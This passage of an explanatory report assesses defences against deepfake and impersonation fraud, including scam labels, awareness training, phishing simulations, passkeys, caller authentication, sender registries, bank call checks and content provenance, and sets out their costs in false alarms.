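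Grading alarms can't improve the underlying detector. If the fraud detector described earlier had a top grade strict enough for half its alarms to be true, that grade would contain about 36 fakes and 36 genuine calls in a million. People would probably take it seriously. The lower grade would contain the other 54 fakes the detector catches, among roughly 10,000 alarms, and people would soon learn to ignore it. Grading therefore helps people heed the most reliable alarms, but they would still miss most of the other fakes. That is better than a single stream of alarms in which people ignore all 90 fakes.

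Blocking by default doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so none of the three causes of fatigue can weaken it. Browsers block when they are certain of an attack and show a warning that users can dismiss when they might be wrong. Such certainty is rare for calls and payments. If the same detector blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 9,999 genuine calls along with 90 fakes. Blocking makes sense where alarms are nearly always right, or where a genuine customer can easily get through another way. If blocking is too disruptive, staff may switch it off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of bedside monitoring, describes wards that disabled alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not keep up with them.

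### "Possible scam" labels on calls

These results come from browsers, hospitals and control rooms, so applying them to phones requires some inference. A "possible scam" label on a call from an unknown number may work much like a browser's phishing warning, because scams are common among such calls and a good detector could be right often enough for people to believe it. A label that marks a familiar voice as a possible clone would usually be wrong, which makes it more like a certificate warning.

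Distrust is the most likely reason for a clone label to fail. With the same detector and 1 fake in 10,000, a person who receives 20 calls and messages a day would see about 73 false labels a year and one true label every 18 months. Labels that appear about every five days are too infrequent to overload anyone, and habituation has time to wear off between them. Bank staff who handle labelled calls from thousands of customers would face distrust, overload and habituation.

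How quickly people lose trust in a label may depend on what they do when they see it. Someone who answers a labelled call and hears their dentist learns that the label was wrong, but someone who never answers labelled calls doesn't find out, and may keep trusting a poor detector while missing calls that matter. Measuring a label's success by how many people decline the call would count missed genuine calls as successes, along with avoided scams.

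Labels may also affect how people treat calls without one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) distinguishes acting on an alert from relying on its silence to mean that all is well. False alarms weaken the first habit, and misses weaken the second. But people only stop trusting silence if they discover the misses, and victims of a cloned voice may discover them late or never. They could come to treat unlabelled calls as safe, which would leave them more exposed to clones the detector misses.

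The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that a label should come with a quick way to check it, such as a button that ends the call and rings the number saved for that person. Without one, the listener can only believe the label or ignore it. Timing matters too. According to *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. A label that appears while the phone is ringing also comes too early, because the caller hasn't yet asked for anything. A warning that appears when the customer tries to pay a new account is closer to the decision to send money.

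A phone maker that labels both nuisance sales calls and cloned voices should make the two labels look different. Vance and colleagues cite a study in which people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk had changed. If one label covered both, people would probably treat a warning about a cloned voice the way they had learned to treat a sales call.

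## Do awareness campaigns and training help people tell fake from genuine?

Awareness campaigns and training courses aim to improve people's judgement of every call, labelled or not. Counting only the fakes people catch doesn't show whether a campaign has raised their sensitivity or merely lowered their criterion, which makes them distrust more genuine messages too.

When fakes are rare, making people more suspicious can lead them to doubt many genuine messages for each extra fake they catch. Suppose that 1 message in 10,000 is fake, and that a campaign raises the share of fakes people catch by ten percentage points and the share of genuine messages they wrongly doubt by one. Among a million messages, people would catch ten more fakes and wrongly doubt about 10,000 more genuine messages, or 1,000 for each extra fake. Someone who receives 20 calls and messages a day would doubt 73 more genuine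 ones a year and catch one more fake about every 14 years.

That campaign would roughly break even in the earlier example, where a successful fraud did as much harm as 1,000 needless checks. On those assumptions, a campaign is worthwhile only if it raises the hit rate by at least ten times as many percentage points as the false alarm rate. The threshold is far lower for unexpected requests for money. If 1 in 100 of those is fake, a campaign does more good than harm even if it raises the false alarm rate by nearly ten times as many percentage points as the hit rate.

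### What viewers notice with and without a warning

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British adults five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Everyone first watched a minute of a genuine interview to get used to his face and voice. One group of 361 people then saw five genuine clips. A second group of 354 saw four of the same clips and a high-quality deepfake. Nobody mentioned deepfakes to either group. When asked afterwards, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

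People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but the presence of a deepfake made no significant difference to their answers either. They seem to have been readier to report oddities rather than better at detecting deepfakes.

A third group of 365 people watched the same clips as the second, but the researchers told them beforehand that at least one was a deepfake and then asked which. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. About 45% picked more than one clip, so they wrongly flagged at least one genuine video. Among those who picked a single clip, 60.7% chose a genuine one.

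The 78.4% is the highest possible miss rate, because some of the people who picked several clips may have included the deepfake. The share who flagged it could be anywhere from 22% to 67%. People who picked one clip were right about twice as often as the 20% expected from guessing, so warned viewers had some ability to find the fake. The experiment can't show how much of that ability came from the warning, because the other groups answered a vaguer question. The warning also told viewers that at least 1 clip in 5 was fake, a more useful tip than any public campaign can offer.

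Viewers who felt confident or knew Cruise well were no better at finding the fake. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) also found that familiarity didn't help. Viewers correctly identified only about 23% of the higher-quality fakes of familiar people, and did worse with well-known celebrities than with lesser-known ones. Their brain activity and eye movements didn't reliably differ between real and fake videos either. If people can't pick up any difference, a warning can change only how readily they call something fake. A daughter's voice may be easier to judge than a celebrity's face, but these results give no reason to count on that.

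### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, measured the effect of a general warning on how people respond to real and deepfake videos. In their first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

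The warning made people more inclined to think the clip they watched was fake, even though it didn't say so. On a seven-point scale, belief that the clip was a deepfake rose by 0.5 points among those who watched the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who watched the real recording.

The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew Romney's party, so the promise was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who thought the footage was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made people 14.1 percentage points less likely to accept that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

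In the first experiment, the warning raised the share of people who called the deepfake fake by almost the same amount, from 24.2% to 35.4%. If both increases applied where 1 video in 10,000 is fake, people would doubt about 9,300 more genuine videos for each extra fake they caught, which is more than nine times the break-even figure.

This was a hard test for a warning, though, because the deepfake put the actor's own face onto a recording of the same actor, and viewers couldn't tell it from the original even without a warning. The warning also appeared directly above a surprising statement, so an advisory read months earlier would probably have a weaker effect. Ternovski and colleagues stress that they tested the alarmist kind of message common in the press, and that other ways of informing people might work better.

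Disbelieving something genuine can do serious harm. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer had relied on the "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. Publicity about deepfakes also helps people dismiss genuine recordings of themselves, an advantage known as the *liar's dividend*.

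A correct label on a specific fake spreads less distrust than a general warning. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports that labels often helped people remember which videos were real and which were deepfakes. But in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. Among American viewers, seeing a deepfake a second time increased the damage but didn't make the claims more believable. Most of the effects had faded by the end of the week.

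*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a scandal harmed reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. The influence that remains after a fake is exposed matters more for faked scandals than for fraud, because an employee who knows that the chief executive's voice is a clone has little reason to send the money.

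### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

Many researchers have tried to train people against fake news, but they disagree about whether the training changes sensitivity or criterion. In the online game Bad News, players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation, and they learn six manipulation techniques, including impersonating people through fake accounts. The designers hoped that practising these techniques would work like a vaccine, and early studies found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards.

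Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. They plotted the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every point on the rating scale, which separates sensitivity from the criterion without assuming two bell curves of equal width. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling the two apart.

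One study of 1,002 people in India did find a clear improvement after they played the Bad News game. But participants rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither their ability to tell fake headlines from real ones nor their general tendency to call headlines fake or real changed significantly. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and six of the eight headlines in each set were fake.

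Practice with feedback has had similar results with news. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke compared it with playing the game Bad News and with no training, and found very strong evidence that the groups did not differ in how well they told true headlines from fake ones.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (February 2026). They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and short videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. Their analysis covers many more people than the one from 2023 and includes training by video. Some of the later game experiments listed by Seabrooke and colleagues also show gains, mostly very small. Training of this kind may therefore improve discrimination slightly.

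Even so, participants in these experiments knew that their task was to judge headlines. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) found that the training had only limited effects in a feed, where, as on a phone call, nobody asks people to look for manipulation.

### Phishing training at work

The best evidence on training in ordinary working life comes from email. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. For eight months in 2023, the hospital sent each of 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. Employees failed if they clicked the link.

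The researchers randomly divided the staff into five groups. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four, they saw training, which was either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. A request to update an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a message about a holiday policy change fooled 30.8%. An organisation that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in August would see failures fall by 94%, and without a control group it might credit the training.

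The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month failed about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier.

Part of the reason is that each round of training reached few people. Typically only about 10% of staff clicked, and the rest saw no lesson, although many of them would click in a later round. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once. People who reached a training page seldom read it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain this, because they completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones.

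Simulated attacks were also rare, so the study was much closer to real life than an experiment in which most items are fake. An employee who receives 50 emails each working day would meet one simulated attack in roughly 1,000 emails. But the researchers measured only clicks on fakes, so they can't show whether trained staff became better at recognising phishing or just warier of links. If missing an attack is as bad as 1,000 needless checks, and 1 email in 1,000 is an attack, training would do no net good if staff also came to distrust an extra 1.7% of their genuine email. If only 1 in 10,000 is an attack, an extra 0.17% would cancel the gain.

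The trial also can't measure whether the simulations themselves reduce misses by making fakes more common, because the control group received the same emails as everyone else, though its members never learned that the emails were tests.

Other controlled trials have found little or no benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which a company sent 14,000 employees eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Employees who received training after a mistake later failed more often than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, Lain's group found that training helped slightly, but people who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well. This suggests that most of the benefit came from a reminder that phishing exists rather than from the lesson. An employer could send that reminder without the course, but repeated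 reminders are likely to lose their effect as people get used to them.

Many earlier studies were more favourable to training. Most took place in laboratories, where volunteers might spend 15 minutes on material that hospital staff closed within seconds. Others tracked real employees over time but had no untrained group for comparison.

Laboratory results may still be a fair guide to how well training works for people who are willing to learn. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had received one without finishing it. Those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho, Mirian and colleagues argue against this explanation, because employees who finished the fixed pages of advice did no better than those who didn't. That is some evidence that the exercise itself helped, but an interactive exercise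 takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one could still be more careful. To settle the question, an employer would have to require a random half of its staff to complete the exercise, then measure how often both halves click on fakes and how often they report or ignore genuine emails.

### Tips that improved discernment

The most encouraging results for deepfakes come from short lessons about what to look for. In an article for The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that both written information and interactive games made people better at spotting political deepfakes. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of lesson and measured errors on both genuine and fake images.

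The study recruited 1,200 Americans, of whom 1,112 remained after checks on attention and honesty. Some read tips about common flaws in AI images, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows or garbled text. Others saw the same tips with an example image for each, or played a game where they had to find the flaws. Others practiced for ten rounds with feedback, or received an explanation of how image generators work. Each participant then judged 15 images, ten of them fake.

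People without a lesson caught 61.3% of the fakes. Written tips raised this to 68.8%, and illustrated tips to 74.3%. The other three lessons made no significant difference. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 600 new participants, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. Illustrated tips again raised the share of fakes caught, from 68.5% to 81.1%. Written tips and the game also helped this time.

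Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved discernment without making people more sceptical of real images, but the evidence that scepticism didn't increase is weaker. In the main experiment, people who had seen illustrated tips recognised 80.0% of the real images, while people without a lesson recognised 84.0%. The difference was not significant, but the data were consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of about nine percentage points. The researchers also tested whether any change was smaller than five points in either direction, and the results were inconclusive. In the second experiment, the game made people significantly worse at recognising real images.

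However, the averages in the main experiment imply that illustrated tips did improve sensitivity, raising d′ from about 1.3 to 1.5. If people had only become more suspicious, the rise in false alarms would have come with a rise in hits of about six percentage points, so a little over half of the 13-point gain came from better discernment. In the second experiment, nearly all of the gain did.

The table shows what these changes would mean if they still held when 1 item in 10,000 is fake. The break-even figure for the last column is 1,000.

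| Intervention | Rise in fakes caught (percentage points) | Rise in genuine items doubted (percentage points) | Extra genuine items doubted per extra fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning (Ternovski and colleagues) | 11.2 | 10.4 | about 9,300 |
| Written tips (Geissler and colleagues), main experiment | 7.5 | 1.0 | about 1,300 |
| Written tips, second experiment | 11.3 | 5.6 | about 5,000 |
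| Illustrated tips, main experiment | 13.0 | 4.0 | about 3,100 |
| Illustrated tips, second experiment | 12.6 | 0.2 | about 170 |
| Game, main experiment | 4.4 | 2.6 | about 6,000 |
| Game, second experiment | 9.2 | 8.5 | about 9,200 |

The last column is very rough because small differences in false alarms change it greatly, and each participant saw only five real images. Even the five-point margin was too loose for rare fakes. If 1 in 10,000 images is fake, a five-point rise in false alarms means people doubt about 500 more real images for every fake in circulation. Still, specific tips did better than a general warning in every row, and illustrated tips in the second experiment were well within the break-even figure.

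Training may be less likely to make people distrust genuine material if it includes genuine examples. Geissler and colleagues discuss an earlier programme that repeatedly trained people to spot synthetic faces and left them more likely to call any face synthetic. Its designers suspected this happened because the training contained no real faces.

These gains may not last long. After two weeks, none of the lessons had a significant effect in the main experiment. In the second experiment, people who had seen illustrated tips still caught 77.5% of the fakes, while people without a lesson caught 68.9%. Ho, Mirian and colleagues cite research in which improvements from security training disappeared after one month in one case and within four or five months in others.

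Visual tips will also go out of date, and Geissler and colleagues warn that people may wrongly apply them to audio or video. For example, looking for merged fingers doesn't help with a cloned voice. People would therefore need regular new lessons for each medium. A two-minute lesson every month would take 24 minutes a year. Based on the FBI's figures for AI-related losses, that is twice as much time as would be worth spending even if the lessons prevented every loss.

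## Which technical checks work without anyone suspecting a fake?

A check can work without anyone suspecting a fake if it requires genuine users to prove their identity every time. For example, a cash machine requires a PIN from every customer, and the PIN works equally well whether one customer in ten is a thief or one in a million. Checks like this don't need monthly lessons, and because they don't examine a voice or a face, better cloning software doesn't weaken them.

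The share of impostors it stops is

share stopped = share of attempts that meet the check × share of those that find no way round it

A check that doesn't depend on anyone's suspicion stops the same share of impostors however rare they are. If 60% of impostors meet the check and a tenth of those get round it, it stops 54%. The share of impostors who meet the check will usually be lower than the share of ordinary traffic it covers, because criminals move to wherever it doesn't apply.

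Genuine people fail such checks too, for instance by forgetting a PIN. If 1% of them fail, a million interactions produce about 10,000 failures, roughly as many as the false alarms from the detector described earlier. These failures do less harm, because the person who failed usually tries again and no employee has to decide whether to believe an alarm. But if a help desk lets in people who have failed, its staff face the same problem as before, because they must pick out a rare impostor among many honest customers who have lost their phones.

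### Passkeys and security keys

A passkey replaces a password with two linked keys, which are very long numbers. One key makes signatures that the other can verify, but nobody can work out the signing key from the verifying key.

1. When someone sets up a passkey, their phone or computer creates a new pair of keys for that site. It keeps the private key and sends the site the public one.
2. At each sign-in, the site sends a challenge, a random number that it hasn't used before.
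3. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or passcode, and the device signs the challenge with the private key.
4. The site verifies the signature with the public key and lets the user in.

A security key is a small separate device that stores the private key and does the signing.

The browser also ties each passkey to the site's address, so the check works even when the customer is fooled. If a criminal builds a perfect copy of a bank's website at a slightly different address, the browser finds no passkey for that address and has nothing to sign with. The criminal can't relay the real bank's challenge either, because the signed data include the address the customer is visiting.

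A code sent by text message is not tied to a website's address, so a victim can type it into any site. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes fake courier messages that led victims to give away these codes. Criminals then added victims' cards to Google Pay or Apple Pay, or logged in to victims' bank accounts.

Attacks on passkeys exist, but they take much more work. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) describes two attacks on FIDO2, the technical standard behind passkeys. In one, a corrupted device generates keys that the attacker already knows. In the other, the attacker alters the browser's list of authorities trusted to vouch for websites, so a fake site can pass as the real one. Both attacks involve tampering with the victim's equipment, and the paper concludes that the claim of phishing resistance largely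 holds.

Genuine users also fail less often with passkeys. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes them, collected figures from member companies in 2025. Passkey sign-ins succeeded 93% of the time and took 8.5 seconds, compared with 63% and 31.2 seconds for other methods. People who have set up a passkey may be more comfortable with technology than other users, which could explain part of the gap. The figures also don't show how many attacks passkeys stop.

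Passkey coverage is still partial. About 93% of accounts at those companies could have a passkey, but only 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use. Three quarters of the 11,000 consumers it surveyed had enabled at least one, but only 49% used them regularly where they could. Employers are further behind. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reports that 93% of organisations had started adopting passkeys, but only 13% had deployed them at scale.

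### Ways round a passkey

A passkey adds little protection if the site also accepts a password and a texted code. A copied site can leave out the passkey button and ask for the password, so the customer has to notice that the button is missing. Singapore's government added passkeys to Singpass, its national digital identity service, on 1 July 2026 as a defence against phishing. Users select the passkey option on the login page, so a copied page could omit it and offer the older methods for as long as Singpass accepts them.

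Singapore's losses to phishing fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026. Singpass passkeys can't explain the drop, because they were introduced the day after the period ended.

Attackers can also get around a passkey through account recovery. If a site restores access through an emailed link, anyone who controls the email account can get in. If it restores access after a phone call, a help-desk employee has to judge a voice that may be cloned. It is safer for users to register a second passkey or a security key in advance, so that recovery requires the same kind of proof as an ordinary sign-in.

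A passkey also can't help when the genuine customer signs in and sends the money to a criminal. Victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. Del Mastro, who wired the ransom herself, and the staff who sent Fideuram's €95 million would have passed any sign-in check. In frauds like these, the caller is the one who needs to prove their identity.

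### Signed caller identity

Criminals can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which is known as *spoofing*. The American defence is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards under which phone companies sign calls. The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The company at the other end verifies the signature with a public key. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal by the American communications regulator to tighten the rules, defines the grades:

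- **A:** the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
- **B:** it knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to the number.
- **C:** it can't meet either standard, often because the call came from abroad.

Even a correct A grade authenticates only the number. The framework can show that a number may be spoofed, but it doesn't tell people who is calling, as the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) explains. A criminal who obtains a number legitimately can get an A grade and then imitate anyone's voice.

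Many grades are also wrong. The phone company Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played a deepfake of Joe Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had received an A or a B. Phone companies grade their own customers' calls, and they have faced little risk of punishment for grading them wrongly. The body that governs the system told FCC staff that the only companies whose signing rights it had permanently withdrawn on its own initiative were those that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data.

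Nearly half of calls arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on the vendor's own customers, puts the signed share at 54.8% and the share with an A attestation at 33.8%. STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks, which smaller carriers have been slow to adopt. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones.

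In TransNexus' figures, robocalls (automated calls) made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of those graded A and 7.8% of those graded C. An A therefore halves the odds that a call is a robocall, and a C multiplies them by about 2.6. That is weak evidence, about as strong as hearing a voice that sounds as odd as the average fake in the earlier example. The figures are only a loose guide to impersonation, because some robocalls are legitimate and many impostors don't automate their calls.

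People may read much more into a grade than that. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), a call graded A can qualify for a mark of legitimacy, such as a green tick, on the recipient's screen. A tick on a spoofed bank call could do more harm than no signing at all, because it gives the victim a reason to be less careful. The FCC has proposed that phone companies show such a mark only if they also deliver the caller's verified name.

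Blocking spoofed calls can work without the recipient having to judge anything. Since December 2022, Singapore's phone companies have blocked calls from abroad that falsely display a Singapore number. According to IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator, international calls displaying a Singapore number fell from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. The companies judged 12 million of the 2023 calls to be spoofed and blocked them. But criminals can still call from a foreign number or get a local SIM card, and Singapore's police cut off more than 47,500 scam-related mobile lines in the first half of 2026.

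### Registered names on text messages

Texts from businesses often show a name instead of a number. If anyone can use any name, a criminal can send texts under a bank's name. Singapore therefore requires every organisation that sends texts under a name to register it. Since 31 January 2023, phones have shown messages from unregistered senders as "Likely-SCAM", a change announced in IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). The number of registered organisations rose from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by December 2023.

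IMDA reports that scam cases involving text messages fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. Singapore's digital ministry later told parliament that scams beginning with a text fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025, while those beginning with a phone call fell by 19% (MDDI, 2026). Neither comparison has a control group, and the government introduced other measures during the same years. Even so, falls this large and lasting are better evidence than most of the awareness campaigns described earlier have.

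The registry protected one channel, but fraud overall kept growing. Singapore's police recorded 13,576 scams in the first half of 2022 and 22,853 in the first half of 2023, when registration took effect, and the total didn't begin to fall until 2025. Some criminals bypass the registry. The police describe fake courier messages sent through Apple's iMessage from random email addresses or overseas numbers, which don't use a registered name.

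Business email fraud also grew, from 156 cases in the first half of 2025 to 262 a year later, and losses nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. Neither sender registration nor call blocking covers email. The figures don't show whether the same criminals switched channels, but when one type of scam falls while another grows, the fall can overstate what a check has achieved.

Australia introduced a similar system on 1 July 2026. Phones now show texts from unregistered senders as "Unverified" and group them in a single thread. Communications regulator ACMA's *International telecommunications providers SMS Sender ID Register fact sheet* (2025) notes that the rules don't directly affect texts sent from ordinary phone numbers. The label therefore won't appear if someone uses an ordinary number to pose as a daughter with a new phone.

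The label also leaves recipients to judge whether a text is genuine. ACMA's *Getting text messages businesses and organisations* warns that an "Unverified" text may be a scam or may come from a real business that hasn't registered. If many real businesses don't register, people will learn to ignore the label, as they did with warnings about faulty website certificates. Blocking texts from unregistered names would avoid that, but it would also stop every genuine text from those businesses.

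### Is the bank really calling?

A bank knows whether its own staff are on the phone to a customer, and its app can show the customer. Several banks now do this, but some designs still rely on the customer being suspicious.

| Design | What happens during a fake call | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monzo's call status | A page in the app shows that the bank isn't calling | Suspect the call and open the page |
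| Notifications from Singapore's major banks | No notification appears | Notice that it is missing |
| Starling's call status | A message appears when the customer opens the app to pay | Read the message and believe it |
| Android's verified financial calls | The phone ends the call | Nothing |

Monzo, a British bank, linked its app to its support staff's phone system so that customers can check whether a call is really from the bank. Burner (2024), in *Battling Impersonation Scams*, reports that customers use the feature to report about 700 suspected frauds a month. Those customers were already suspicious enough to check. Customers who believe the caller have no reason to open the app, though they need the check most.

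Starling, another British bank, shows the same information whether or not the customer is suspicious. According to Finextra's *Starling Bank bids to curtail bank impersonation scams*, a customer who opens the app to make a payment sees a message such as "We aren't calling you". The article adds that 84% of British adults know about bank impersonation scams, which still cost about £78.9 million a year. According to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*, Revolut's app automatically detects when a customer opens it during a call and shows whether the other person is a Revolut agent.

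Google's version for Android phones requires no decision from the customer. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with that bank's app and hangs up if the app reports that the bank isn't calling. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026) names Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first participants. Banks can also list numbers they never call from, and the phone then ends any call that displays one of them.

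This works like a detector with a very low false alarm rate, because the phone checks the bank's records instead of interpreting a voice. It can still make mistakes if those records are incomplete, for example when an outside call centre phones on the bank's behalf. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says the feature doesn't support all banks or all calls. The feature also requires Android 11 or later, and the customer must have installed the bank's app and signed in.

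A criminal can avoid the Android check by calling from a number that doesn't belong to the bank. Starling's message appears whatever number the caller uses, but it covers only the bank's own calls, so it doesn't contradict a caller who claims to be a police officer. In most of Singapore's government impersonation scams, the first caller poses as someone from a bank, phone company or financial firm, then transfers the victim to a supposed official. The police also report that victims still hand over cash and valuables in person or deposit cash at machines, so they may never open the payment screen.

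### Is it really my daughter's phone?

In 2026 Google extended the idea to calls from friends and relatives with a feature called fake call detection. According to nocash.ro, the caller's phone silently sends an encrypted confirmation to the recipient's phone. If none arrives, the recipient's phone contacts the phone that supposedly made the call. If that phone reports that it isn't calling anyone, the recipient gets a warning to hang up.

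The quality of the clone doesn't matter, because the phones never analyse the voice. The warning should also rarely be wrong, since it appears only after the contact's own phone has reported that it isn't making the call. If that phone is switched off, it can't send that report, and presumably no warning appears.

Both people need Google's calling, messaging and contacts apps on Android 12 or later. If half of all people had them, and users were spread evenly among families and friends, the feature would cover only a quarter of pairs of people. It also checks a contact's phone only when the call displays that contact's saved number. Del Mastro's caller used an unknown number, so the feature would not have checked the call.

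Encrypted messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal offer a related check, usually called contact-key verification. Two people compare a code derived from their accounts' keys, ideally face to face. If the codes match, no one between them is intercepting their messages, and the app can warn them if either person's key later changes. Both people have to make this effort before anything has gone wrong.

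Key-change warnings also have the base-rate problem, because a key can change when someone gets a new phone. A person with 100 contacts who each replace their phone every three years could see about 33 false alarms a year. Account takeovers are probably rare by comparison, so most people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

A matching key shows that a message came from the right account or device, but someone else may be using it. Singapore's police recorded 391 cases in the first half of 2026 in which criminals used compromised WhatsApp accounts to ask the owners' contacts for money. If a criminal is using the owner's phone, the key is genuine and the check passes.

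### Signed photos and videos

Provenance records in media files are the hardest of these checks to make useful. C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a standard for embedding a signed record in a file. The record can list who made the file, which tools they used, and how the file has since changed. Software can verify the signature and detect changes made to the file after signing.

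Hardly any images from news publishers carry a C2PA record. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey by the news industry's technical standards body, examined 7,350 images from 477 publishers in November 2026 and found a record in only 0.54% of them, about 40 images.

A missing record is informative only if genuine images usually have one. Let c be the share of genuine images that carry a record, and suppose that no fake carries one. Then

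odds of a fake when the record is missing = odds before × 1 / (1 − c)

The table applies this to a base rate of 1 fake in 10,000.

| Share of genuine images with a record | Chance that an image without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 0.54% | 1 in 9,946 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 101 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 2 |

So few genuine images have records today that a missing record barely changes the odds that an image is fake. Someone who rejected every image without a record would have a false alarm rate equal to the share of genuine images that lack one. Even if 99% of genuine images had records, that person would reject 100 genuine images for each fake.

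An image with a record isn't necessarily a photograph, either. In July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) found records in 15 of 6,845 images, none of them signed by a camera maker. OpenAI, which labels the images its models generate, had signed six, IPTC itself four, and the design software companies Adobe and Canva the other five.

Thirteen of the 15 records were valid. One had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a website compresses a picture to load faster. Publishing a genuine photo can therefore break its record. A forger can also remove a record that identifies an image as AI-made, for instance by taking a screenshot.

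Platforms don't always read the labels that survive. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those images used a different kind of embedded label, but C2PA records also depend on platforms reading them.

A valid camera record is much stronger evidence that a photo is real than a missing record is that it's fake. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) argues that proving a photo is real is far easier than proving one is fake. But cameras can still sign false images. Wikiwand's *Content Credentials* describes a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III, discovered in 2025, that let people combine a false image with an authentic one and get a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates. Even a camera without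 this flaw can photograph a fake on a screen, and its record would accurately show when it took the picture.

Coverage is growing from this low level. IPTC's figure was 0.09% in May 2026, although it surveyed fewer publishers then. Google's Pixel 10 now supports the records too. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry campaign for the standard, says this makes them available to millions of people. But the table suggests that steady growth across the whole web will help little for years, because a missing record becomes useful evidence of a fake only when almost every genuine image has one.

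Smaller groups could reach that point much sooner. A newspaper could issue signing cameras to all its photographers and refuse any picture they send without a valid record. An insurer could accept photos of damage only through an app that signs them as the customer takes them. Nearly every genuine image would then have a record because the organisation requires one, and a photographer or customer whose image failed the check could send it again.

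## Which procedures work when a voice or face can be copied?

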